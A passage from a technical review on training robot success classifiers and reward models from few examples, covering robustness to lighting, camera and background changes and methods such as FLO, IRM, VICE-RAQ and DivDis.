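The 200 successes therefore come from about ten attempts, with an average of 20 nearly identical images from each. Features that change between attempts, such as how the gripper holds the card, take about ten independent values, while the lighting and the table were probably the same in every attempt.

This does little harm while the robot stays where it is. The failures come from the same attempts as the successes, so the lamp is equally common in both groups and wouldn't help an ideal classifier tell them apart. The classifiers for the different tasks were 95 to 99 percent accurate, but the test images probably came from the same setup, in which case these figures don't measure accuracy under another lamp.

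The variety of the failures matters too. In every success, the gripper is close to the slot, so a classifier trained only on obvious failures could learn to check the gripper's position and ignore the card. *PAKT* uses about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task and deliberately includes near misses, such as a part that is only halfway in, sits at an angle or touches the wrong slot. According to the paper, near misses make false rewards less common, but it doesn't report a test without them.

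When necessary, HIL-SERL also collects extra images of the views a classifier gets wrong. This should help because a robot can learn to exploit even rare mistakes.

Both systems also keep nuisance features out of the camera images or hold them fixed. PAKT uses only cameras on the robot's wrist, with fixed exposure. HIL-SERL crops its images to the relevant part of the scene. During policy training, PAKT varies the robot's starting position by up to 2 cm in each direction and its rotation by about 3 degrees. HIL-SERL varies the starting position by 2 to 8 cm on most tasks and not at all on three. For policies, Xing and colleagues similarly recommend holding fixed whatever is unimportant or hard to vary and systematically varying the rest.

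General-purpose reward models need examples of failure from many tasks, but large robot datasets contain mostly successes. *RoboReward* (2026) therefore creates failures from successful recordings, by cutting them off before the task is done or by pairing them with descriptions of other tasks. These failures are numerous and varied, but they can still miss the ones that a particular robot will make. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained their drawer-opening robot with the larger RoboReward model, and successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together in all three training runs.

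### A new lamp

None of these studies ranks lighting, background, camera and objects by how much trouble they cause. *Data Scaling Laws* found that changes of environment caused more difficulty than changes of object, but it changed everything in the environment at once. Xing and colleagues concentrated on the camera because viewpoints differ so much between existing datasets. *RoHIL* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) changed only the lighting, and its results show how a robot that has practised under a single set of lamps can perform when the lighting changes.

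Researchers trained policies with HIL-SERL for 30,000 to 95,000 steps per task at one workstation. That is a lot of experience, but all of it was under one lighting setup. They then moved the lighting 60 percent of the way from the original to the most extreme tested. To add variety without more robot practice, they used an image-generating model to redraw the recordings under four other kinds of light, and continued training the policies on the redrawn recordings. The table shows success rates under the changed light, each over 60 trials.

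| Task | One lighting setup | With redrawn recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 43% | 100% |
| Insert a USB plug | 50% | 100% |
| Wipe a table | 33% | 87% |
| Circuit breaker task | 13% | 83% |

The redrawn recordings alone were not enough. In a separate test on the USB task, the team used ordinary training without the original recordings of the robot's own attempts. The robot succeeded in 57 percent of trials under the changed light and only 33 percent under the original light. To reach 100 percent under both, the team had to keep many of the original recordings and penalize drifting too far from the original policy.

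RoHIL doesn't test whether the success classifier would still work under the new light, because the redrawn recordings keep their original rewards. But the same technique should suit a classifier, since changing the light doesn't change whether the plug is in its socket. A user could turn each success photograph into five, all with the same label. They would need to redraw the failures in the same way, or the classifier could use the artificial lighting to tell successes from failures.

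Artificial variety is most useful when it resembles the conditions the robot will meet. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes policies trained on 200 demonstrations under one white light and tested under six others. One method added copies of the demonstrations relit with IC-Light, an existing program. It did less well under everyday lighting but better under red, green and blue light, possibly because its copies looked more like scenes under coloured light.

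## Can a few examples be enough for a learner that has seen other tasks?

A learner that starts from scratch needs varied photographs to find out that lamps, tablecloths and gripper positions don't matter. But these features are irrelevant to most household tasks, so a learner could discover this from other tasks and apply it to a new one. In the four-feature mug example, a learner that already ignores the lamp, the gripper and the cloth has two readings to consider instead of 16: either the mug must be on the coaster, or anything counts as success. The same blue cloth can then appear in every photograph without misleading the learner.

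Xie and colleagues proposed Few-Shot Learning of Objectives (FLO), which trains a success classifier by *meta-learning*, in which a program practises learning on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. For a new task, FLO needs five success examples and no failures.

### One step from five photographs

Each practice task has labelled images of both success and failure. The program repeats four steps:

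1. Pick a practice task and draw five of its success images.
2. Adjust the classifier with one step of gradient descent on those five images.
3. Test the adjusted classifier on other images from the same task, including failures.
4. Change the classifier's *starting* parameters so that the adjusted version would have done better on the test.

Let θ be the starting parameters and f(*o*; θ) the estimated probability that image *o* shows success. Step 2 moves the parameters in the direction that raises the scores of the five successes:

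θ′ = θ + α ∇ Σ log f(*o*; θ)

Here α is the size of the step. Steps 3 and 4 look for the θ that minimises the adjusted classifier's loss, added up over all the practice tasks:

Σ_successes −log f(*o*; θ′) + Σ_failures −log(1 − f(*o*; θ′))

Step 2 uses only successes because that is all the user will provide. The test in step 3 must include failures, because otherwise a classifier that accepted every image would get a perfect score. The practice tasks therefore teach the classifier how far to generalise from five successes. When the user brings a new task, the program runs only step 2.

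An invented example shows how this can teach the classifier to ignore the robot's arm. Suppose the network reduces each image to two numbers, one for the mug (+1 on the coaster, −1 off it) and one for the arm (+1 on the left, −1 on the right). It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Both weights start at 0, so every image gets a probability of 0.5.

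All five success images show the mug on the coaster, and four happen to show the arm on the left. With α = 1, one gradient step sets the mug's weight to 2.5 and the arm's to 1.5. The table compares the resulting scores with those of a network that has no number for the arm.

| Test image | Score with arm | Score without arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster, arm left | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Mug on coaster, arm right | 0.73 | 0.92 |
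| Mug off coaster, arm left | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Mug off coaster, arm right | 0.02 | 0.08 |

If the four kinds of test image are equally common, the average loss is 0.17 when the network represents the arm and 0.08 when it doesn't. Step 4 therefore pushes the network to stop representing the arm. In the real method, the gradient step changes every layer, not just two weights, but it pushes the network in the same direction.

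The two networks differ most when the user's examples vary least. If the arm were on the left in all five images, the first network would give the mug and the arm equal weight. It would then score a mug off the coaster at 0.5 whenever the arm was on the left, while the second network's scores would not change.

### Who decides what to ignore

The classifier can learn from the practice tasks to ignore the arm only if the arm's position varies independently of success, so Xie's team placed it at random in every picture. For tasks that involved arranging two objects, they photographed many pairs in many relative positions. They then labelled the photographs separately for each task, such as "the first object is to the left of the second". This gave them 122 tasks with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. They used many images in several tasks, so there were only 5,490 different images.

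In a second set of tasks, a simulated robot had to bend a string of beads, which the team call a rope, into a given shape. A program created the goal shapes by moving the gripper at random until some bead had shifted by more than 10 cm. It then made 30 success images of each shape, varying the rope's position across the table, choosing one of five colours and slightly changing the shape. There were 360 practice tasks. Most of the failure images were successes from other tasks, so they varied in colour and position in the same way, and the classifier couldn't use colour to tell successes from failures.

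So the designers still had to know what was irrelevant, but they only had to build this into the data once, for all later tasks. The same approach would cause trouble if a user wanted something unusual, such as straightening only red ropes. Five photographs of straight red ropes would probably not be enough, because the classifier had learned from 360 tasks that colour never matters. Xie and colleagues also describe no deliberate changes of lighting. If a lamp stayed on through all 122 tasks, the classifier could not learn from them whether the lamp matters.

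Someone who has only one task would also need thousands of images from other tasks before FLO's five examples are enough, while HIL-SERL's users can label 1,200 images for a single task in about five minutes.

### Results with five examples

The team compared FLO with two simpler ways of using the same five images. One rewarded the robot for reducing the pixel-by-pixel difference between its view and the nearest example. The other rewarded it for reducing the difference between an autoencoder's compressed descriptions of those two images. In the rope test, the team also trained robots using the true distance between the rope's shape and the goal shape.

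| Test | FLO | Pixels | Autoencoder | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object in a simulated room (success rate) | 77.8% | 33.0% | 44.0% | not tested |
| Shaping a rope (median distance from goal, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

In the first test, an agent had to walk up to a particular object in a room that also contained other objects. The classifier had been trained on 100 tasks of this kind. The test put the target objects in new positions with different objects around them, but the targets themselves had appeared in training, so the classifier may have recognised some of them. The rope test used 30 new shapes.

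The team also tested FLO on a physical arm, with 20 arrangement tasks and objects that the classifier had never seen. A planner chose the arm's movements by predicting what the camera would see. With the pixel and autoencoder methods, the planner mostly moved the arm toward its position in the example photograph, regardless of the objects. FLO was much more successful. The classifier caused only about half of its failures on single tasks, and the planner or its predictions caused the rest.

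Most of the classifier's mistakes involved unfamiliar objects lying nearby. It had learned to ignore only the kinds of irrelevant objects that appeared in its practice images. Xie and colleagues suggest practising with a wider range of irrelevant objects.

The other weakness was that the robot could exploit the classifier. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the robot earned a high reward without making the right shape, even though the reward was zero unless the classifier was confident. The team suggest retraining the classifier on the robot's attempts, as VICE does. But that could bring back the problem of mismatched comparison states, for example if the images of the robot's attempts are darker than the user's five photographs.

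Every test used five examples, so the results don't show whether one would have been enough or whether the five had to differ from each other.

### Pretraining in place of practice tasks

FLO's network was small and learned almost everything from its practice tasks. For real photographs, only its first layer came from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Developers of newer success detectors usually start from a much larger pretrained model, often a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. Such a model was trained on images of many scenes in different lighting, so it may already ignore differences in lighting. But nobody chose what it ignores with robot tasks in mind, so developers have to test for that.

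*ProgressVLA* (2026) tests this directly. Its progress estimator judges how much of a task is done from a written instruction and the first and current images of an attempt. One version learned only from demonstrations on the robot in question, 50 to 100 per task. The other first learned from a large collection of recordings of other robots. Researchers then recorded new successful demonstrations, some with a desk lamp added and some with an unfamiliar object replacing the usual one. The table shows how often the estimate rose above 0.9 in the last ten steps, as it should when the task is finished.

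| Scene | This robot's data only | Pretrained on other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 82.1% |
| Desk lamp added | 3.6% | 80.8% |
| Unfamiliar object | 37.5% | 81.2% |

Without pretraining on robot data, the estimator missed nearly every success when one lamp was added. It gets its image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, so general visual pretraining apparently wasn't enough by itself. But all the recordings showed successes, so we can't tell from this test whether the version pretrained on robot data would also have given a high score to a failure under the new lamp.

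Other evidence on lighting is more limited. *SkillWrapper* (2025) tested whether a vision-language model could judge if statements about a scene were true, using five arrangements under each of two lighting conditions. The model did well except in a few very difficult cases, such as objects in heavy shadow. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned an older model, MiniGPT-4, on recordings from two robot datasets. The model handled changes in the wording of the task better than changes in the picture. What it learned in one environment was hard to transfer to another, but a handful of recordings from the new environment was enough to train an accurate detector there.

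### Examples in the prompt

A user can also give a vision-language model examples in the prompt, without any training, which is called *in-context learning*. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They shuffled the frames of a robot video and asked the model what percentage of the task was complete in each one. They shuffled the frames because the model tended to give steadily rising percentages when they were in order, whatever the robot did. If the percentages put the shuffled frames in nearly the right order, the model had probably recognised the robot's progress.

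They tested this on 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot. Without examples, the order of the percentages correlated positively with the true order in just over 60 percent of the videos, and the median correlation was 0.12. Adding one example video of the same task, with the correct percentages, raised these figures to 90 percent and 0.37. On 13 of the tasks, they tried up to five examples, and the average correlation kept improving as they added more.

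The method can also detect success, because a failed attempt often contains repetitive movements that are hard to put in order. In six simulated tasks, one example raised the detector's accuracy from 71 to 75 percent. The share of accepted attempts that had succeeded rose from 71 to 85 percent, but the detector still missed about three in ten successes.

It is less clear what the model learned from the examples. Videos of people doing the same task helped, which suggests that the model could use them despite the difference between a human hand and a gripper. But videos of other tasks helped too, so part of the benefit may have come from showing the model how to assign percentages.

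*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with 8 billion parameters, to reward simulated robots. When the team added a successful demonstration to the prompt on two tasks, the robots learned worse policies than without it. The team suspect that the longer input made the judgment harder. They measured how well robots learned from the rewards, which is a stricter test than putting frames in order, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

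Developers can also train a model specifically to use an example. In *VICTR*, Clark, Feng and Zhang (2026) describe an estimator that judges a robot's progress by comparing its current view with a reference video. On unfamiliar physical tasks, their system raised the success rate from 6.2 to 23.8 percent. The robot also received matching pieces of the demonstration to guide its actions, so the progress estimates alone may not explain the gain. *ProcVLM* (2026) instead fine-tunes a pretrained reward model on one successful demonstration from each new scene, and illustrates the results with individual tasks such as closing an oven.

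Few studies test whether the examples need to be *varied*. Ma and colleagues changed the number of examples, but none of these studies compares five similar examples with five that differ in lighting or background. It is therefore unclear whether a pretrained model would learn from a change of tablecloth that the cloth doesn't matter, or would rely on what it had already learned about tablecloths.

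### Turning examples into instructions

Gumbsch and colleagues found a better use for demonstrations than putting them in the prompt. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses three to ten demonstrations to rewrite the instruction that the judging model receives. A person first marks the moments in each demonstration when the task is done. The program cuts the demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and the judge labels each clip as success or failure. A second model looks at some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better on

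share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

Because the factor is small, the aim is almost entirely to avoid false successes. In a task where a simulated robot had to put a can in its container, the judge accepted 26.1 percent of the unfinished clips with the original instruction and none with the rewritten one, but the share of successes it recognised fell from 100 to 68.8 percent. Robots usually learned much better with the rewritten instructions. When a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 percent higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original.

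The result is text, so a person can read what it requires and what it ignores. One instruction, for pushing a mug under a coffee machine, includes the sentence "Ignore the robot's arm position or motion." Xie's team built the same invariance into FLO by randomising the arm. But the instruction also requires a small green dot near the machine's spout, probably a marker that the simulator draws at the goal, so a robot in a real kitchen could never satisfy it. Another instruction, for closing a box with its lid, requires the box to be off the table.

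These are shortcuts like the blue cloth. Nothing in three demonstrations of one task in one simulator showed that the green dot was irrelevant, and pretraining didn't prevent the program from including it. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their method could overfit if conditions change after the user records the demonstrations, and suggest recording them from several cameras. The user can also delete the sentence about the dot, which isn't possible when a shortcut is stored in a neural network's weights.

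### A different camera

Researchers have tested changes of camera more often than changes of lighting. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 vision-language models a series of images from a demonstration, then asked how far the task had progressed in a new image. The new image came from the same camera as the demonstration or a different one. The table shows some of the results. The error measures how far the estimates were from the true progress, and the ordering score is 100 if the model puts all the images of an attempt in the correct order.

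| Model | Error, same camera | Error, other camera | Ordering, same camera | Ordering, other camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 72.9 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |

Most models did worse with a different camera, which suggests that they partly matched the new image to the demonstration by its appearance. The drop was generally smaller for newer and stronger models. ProgressLM-3B is the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B model after further training on 45,000 examples. Like FLO, it was trained to use demonstrations on tasks other than those in the test. It had the lowest error of all the models with either camera, but its error still rose by about five points when the camera changed, roughly as much as before the extra training.

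Reward models that don't receive an example have the same difficulty. In *MARVL* (2026), researchers switched between cameras every five steps while a robot carried out a task correctly. The reward from an unmodified vision-language model fluctuated widely, while the reward from a fine-tuned version stayed consistent. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares the rewards for a single attempt seen from two cameras. They differed by 18.5 percent with an earlier method, ReWiND, and by 3.2 percent with the paper's own method, which aims to separate task-relevant changes from the rest of the scene.

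Some developers tell the model where the camera is instead of relying on it to ignore the viewpoint. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts Robometer, the general reward model, to use camera geometry and several views at once. Judging the views together reduced the error in estimated progress by 41 to 69 percent, compared with averaging the estimates from each view.

A good judge should not always give the same answer from every camera, however, because some views don't show whether the task is done. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm put a cube in a tray, and photographed the same final scenes from four angles. In some failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the floor of the tray. From a low camera in front, a vision-language model correctly rejected all 160 cases in which the bottom of the cube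 was above the tray's rim. When the bottom was below the rim, which could hide the gap under the cube, the model wrongly accepted 148 out of 160.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, found a similar pattern in 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, most of them recordings of physical robots. The best of 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent, where guessing would give 50. The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, none got above 60 percent. Further training on robot failures generally didn't help, and all five specialised detectors that could be compared with their original models did worse than those models. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's accuracy by about two points.

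The panel didn't include the newest models, and a detector can do much better on a familiar robot. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on new recordings of a single type of robot. But neither a stronger model nor more examples can supply evidence that the camera doesn't capture. Success photographs from Guan's low camera would look much the same whether the cube was resting in the tray or hovering just above its floor. When a smaller model chose which attempts a robot should learn from, checking each accepted attempt from a second angle raised the robot's final success rate from 75.6 to 94.0 percent.

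## What can be done when the examples still fit several goals?

The three photographs listed in the first table fit four readings of the task. Success might require the mug on the coaster, a blue cloth, both or neither. More photographs taken at the same table can't settle this, and a pretrained model can do so only if it already treats tablecloths the way the user wants. The learner needs information that the photographs don't contain, some of which the user can provide by recording where each picture was taken or by answering questions. Until then, the learner can keep several readings open.

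### Sorting the examples by setting

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels are in deserts, so a network can classify the animals by their backgrounds. But suppose the cows are on grass in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another. The link between cows and grass then varies by country, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Researchers usually shuffle all their training data together, which hides this variation between countries.

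Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the data from each setting separate. It divides the classifier into Φ, which extracts features from the input, and *w*, which turns those features into a prediction. Training then looks for the Φ and *w* that minimise

Σ R_*e*(*w* ∘ Φ), on condition that *w* is the best possible choice for Φ in every setting *e*

R_*e* is the average loss in setting *e*. If a feature's link to the label varies across settings, the best *w* for it varies too, so the condition rules out the feature.

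Suppose the user collects equal numbers of successes and failures in two rooms. The pictures are so blurred that the mug's apparent position correctly distinguishes success from failure only 75 percent of the time. The cloth is usually blue in the successes and white in the failures. The table shows how strongly an ideal classifier should rely on each feature, measured by the logarithm of the odds of success.

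| Feature | Accuracy in room 1 | Accuracy in room 2 | Best log-odds in room 1 | Best log-odds in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug's position | 75% | 75% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cloth's colour | 80% | 90% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

One value suits both rooms for the mug but not for the cloth. IRM therefore selects the mug, although the cloth predicts more accurately in each room. Minimising the loss in the worst room would not select the mug, because the cloth's lowest accuracy, 80 percent, is still higher than the mug's. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this worst-case approach amounts to ordinary training with different weights for the settings.

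The condition on *w* is hard to enforce, since checking any candidate Φ means solving a separate optimisation problem for every setting. The practical version fixes *w* at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ [ R_*e*(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_*e*(*w* · Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether making all the classifier's scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in a setting. For a classifier that uses the cloth with a compromise log-odds of 1.7, smaller scores would reduce the loss in room 1 and larger scores would reduce it in room 2, so both rooms add to the penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

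The percentages in the table come from the main experiment in the IRM paper, which used coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75 percent of them. Colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training setting, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test set.

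| Method | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM performed almost as well as the network given no colour information, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. But this relied on the link between colour and label differing between the two training settings. If the cloth is blue in every success and white in every failure in both rooms, the best way to predict success from its colour is the same in both, so IRM's penalty can't remove the reliance on colour.

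Each setting also needs its own successes and failures. If all the success photographs come from the user's home and all the comparison states come from a laboratory, grouping them by place leaves only one class in each group. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because both halves will show the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations. The user therefore has to know which pictures were taken under different conditions.

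Researchers have since applied the idea to data without labels, in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), and to rewards.

### Rewards that hold for every expert

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each expert who demonstrates a task as a separate setting. The experts all do the task well but have their own preferences, such as a favourite route. A reward that explains every expert's demonstrations should capture the task and leave out the preferences. The method adds the IRM penalty to a discriminator like VICE's.

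In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right. The demonstrations followed three routes, one much more common than the others. Ordinary training produced a reward that overfitted to these demonstrations. With the penalty, the reward accounted for all three routes, which would make it more useful if an obstacle later blocked one of them.

The team also learned rewards for five simulated walking robots from ten demonstrations each. They changed the robots' physical properties, such as body mass, and used the learned rewards to train new policies from scratch. For a two-legged walker with altered body mass, the new policy's average score on the true reward was −3 with an ordinary learned reward and 4,163 with the invariance penalty. A standard penalty that makes the reward smoother scored 3,388, so much of the gain was possible without sorting the data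 by expert. On a one-legged hopper, the smoothness penalty did slightly better than the invariance penalty.

Ovinnikov and colleagues had to choose λ separately for each robot, which they call the method's main limitation. They could compare values because the simulator provided the true reward, which a user with only success photographs wouldn't have. The experiments also used complete demonstrations and numerical states, so they don't show whether the penalty would make a success classifier ignore a lamp or a tablecloth.

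### How many settings does IRM need?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM can find the invariant features in a linear model if it has at least

*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

sufficiently different settings, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the number of dimensions that Φ keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 kept dimensions, that is 100 settings. They describe this result as pessimistic, since two settings were often enough in their experiments.

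*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a simpler condition for linear classifiers. The number of settings must be greater than the number of nuisance dimensions, so 20 nuisance features require 21 settings. With fewer, a classifier that uses nuisance features can satisfy the IRM condition in every training setting and have a lower loss than the classifier the user wants, so IRM selects the wrong one even with unlimited data from each setting.

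The problem is that several unstable features can combine into a stable one. In this invented example, each number measures how strongly a feature indicates success in one room, and the features are equally noisy.

| Room | Lamp | Cloth | Lamp + cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only the first two rooms, the lamp and the cloth each look unreliable, but their sum looks as stable as the mug until it changes in the third room. In general, the weights in such a combination must satisfy one equation per room, so a solution normally exists when there are at least as many nuisance features as rooms.

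This requirement is stricter than the one for eliminating features one at a time. Ten random settings would probably be enough for each of 20 evenly balanced features to change at least once, but IRM also has to rule out combinations of features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even many training settings may not be enough for nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks. They construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data and has a tiny IRM penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier in a setting that differs enough from those in training. If the link between the nuisance features and the label is reversed strongly enough in that setting, the classifier is wrong about 97 percent of the time. IRM can avoid this if the training settings roughly cover the data the classifier will be used on, but then ordinary training should work about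 as well.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. IRM did much better than ordinary training on the coloured digits, but a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the right feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that a restricted form of IRM can fail for reasons other than a shortage of representative settings.

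### Asking about the robot's attempts

A user who can't provide 21 rooms may still be willing to answer some questions. Singh and colleagues combined VICE with yes-or-no questions to a person. Their method, VICE-RAQ, works as follows:

1. Start with the user's success photographs and train the robot with VICE.
2. After a fixed number of steps, find the state since the last question that the classifier considers most likely to be a success.
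3. Show the user the image and ask whether the task is done.
4. If the answer is yes, add the image to the success examples.

If the answer is no, the program adds nothing, because VICE already uses all the robot's states as negatives. If the answer is yes, the state becomes one of about a hundred success examples. It also remains among the negatives, but there are thousands of those, so training strongly pushes the classifier to score it highly.

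Asking about the highest-scoring state is a direct way to find failures that the classifier labels as successes. It also avoids wasting questions on obvious failures, which are easy to collect anyway. A common alternative when labels are hard to get is to ask about the states where the classifier's output is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well.

The team tested the method on a physical arm with 80 success photographs per task. The table shows how many of ten final trials succeeded. The questions-only version trains its classifier on labelled images and doesn't use the robot's other states as negatives.

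| Task | Training time | Questions | VICE only | Questions only | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The user labelled at most 0.4 percent of the robot's steps. On the bookshelf task, 75 answers were useless without VICE's negatives, but combined with those negatives, they raised the number of successes from six to ten. In simulation, the combination also worked with only ten success images per task. It opened the door in nearly every trial and clearly outperformed both simpler versions at opening the door and picking up a ball.

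The questions may also help with nuisance features, although the team didn't test this. Each yes adds a success example from the robot's own camera, with the same lamp and tablecloth it practises with. This makes the success examples more like the robot's states in everything except the task, so lighting becomes less useful for telling them apart.

But the rule for choosing questions is poor at finding successes that the classifier wrongly rejects. Suppose the classifier has learned to require a blue cloth, and the robot puts the mug on the coaster when the cloth is white. This state gets a low score, so the program asks the user about it only if no other state since the last question scored higher. Otherwise, the user doesn't find out that the classifier missed a success.

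Someone also has to be available to answer questions while the robot trains. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that about 50 questions per task is still a significant number and suggest that choosing them better could reduce it.

### Asking which features differ

Questions can also be about features instead of success. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), a person compares two images and says, for example, in which one the door is open wider, the lighting is brighter or the robot is closer to the door. A person can answer these questions without measuring an angle or a distance. The user also specifies which features matter for the tasks the robot will have to do, such as the door's angle but not the brightness.

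The method uses the answers to train an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers. Ideally, each number represents one feature, so that changing the lamp affects only the number for brightness. To achieve this, a second network generates pairs of artificial images from such lists, and a third is trained to distinguish these pairs from real ones with the same kind of label. The encoder learns to recover the numbers used to make each artificial image.

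The robot then practises reaching goals, using only the numbers for the features that the user marked as relevant. If *e*(*s*) is this part of the list for the current image and *z* is the same part for the goal, the reward is

r = −‖*e*(*s*) − *z*‖²

A single goal image can therefore be enough. The lamp no longer affects the reward, even if it was on in the goal image and is off now.

The experiments took place in simulation with 256 or 512 labelled training images. A robot had to push objects, pick them up or open a door, and some versions included extra objects, random lighting or random colours for the object and the table. The method learned faster than earlier goal-reaching methods that used an autoencoder, and its advantage was larger in more complex scenes. It worked even though the encoder separated the features imperfectly. Features are hard to separate when they rarely vary independently.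 For example, the gripper and the object move together when the robot is holding the object.

This helps more than a set of success examples because the user states directly what matters. But if the user doesn't think of the tablecloth, it will be left out. The features also have to suit the task. Separate positions for the mug and the coaster would describe a goal in which both have fixed places. To express "mug on coaster, wherever the coaster is", the user would need to ask about the distance between them.

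### Keeping rival classifiers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, argue that methods that learn only one classifier, including IRM, can't resolve a true ambiguity because they have to choose between features that fit the data equally well. Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but differ elsewhere, then uses a few extra labels to choose one.

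DivDis uses a single network with several outputs, called *heads*, each of which acts as a classifier. All the heads learn to label the training examples correctly. The program also shows them unlabelled images from the conditions in which the classifier will be used, and penalises each pair of heads for the mutual information between their predictions:

Σ p(*y*₁, *y*₂) log [ p(*y*₁, *y*₂) / ( p(*y*₁) p(*y*₂) ) ]

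Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two heads' predictions, and the sum covers all four combinations of success and failure. The result is zero if the two predictions are statistically independent.

Suppose the unlabelled images show the mug on or off the coaster and a blue or white cloth, with all four combinations equally common. If one head uses the mug's position and the other uses the cloth's colour, they agree on half of the images and the mutual information between their predictions is 0. It is 1 bit if both use the cloth's colour, and also if the second head always predicts the opposite of the first on these images. Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement because two heads can disagree on every image while relying on the same feature. A further, optional penalty stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled images the same label.

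To choose between the heads, the program finds the images on which their predictions differ most, and a person labels them. The four readings that still fit the three mug photographs show how efficient this can be. The table shows how two new photographs would be labeled under each reading.

| Reading | Mug on coaster, white cloth | Mug off coaster, blue cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Mug must be on coaster | success | failure |
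| Cloth must be blue | failure | success |
| Both | failure | failure |
| Neither | success | success |

Each of the four readings gives a different pair of answers, so two labels are enough to identify the right one. Asking about the highest-scoring state, as VICE-RAQ does, could fail to narrow them down, because that state may well show the mug on the coaster on a blue cloth, which counts as success under all four readings.

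Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the training images, every water bird had a water background and every land bird had a land background. The researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two classifiers | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two separately trained networks | 34.8% |
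| The same, choosing one with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between ordinary networks hardly helped because both had probably learned to use the background. DivDis normally used 16 extra labels, but with four it still outperformed two methods that used 128 labels for further training. On the images of digits and vehicles from Shah's team, standard networks relied entirely on the digit. DivDis needed only one label to find the better head, and it reached over 75 percent accuracy when the vehicle determined the right answer, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

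A person can sometimes choose between the heads without labelling anything new. Lee and colleagues produced heat maps that showed which part of an image each head used. One head relied mainly on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could pick the right head from the heat maps for a single training image. In the mug task, the user could reject a head whose heat map highlighted the tablecloth.

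The results were weaker on a benchmark of celebrity photographs. When the researchers used labels for each group to tune the methods, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for a method called JTT. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6 percent, while DivDis stayed at 55.0 percent.

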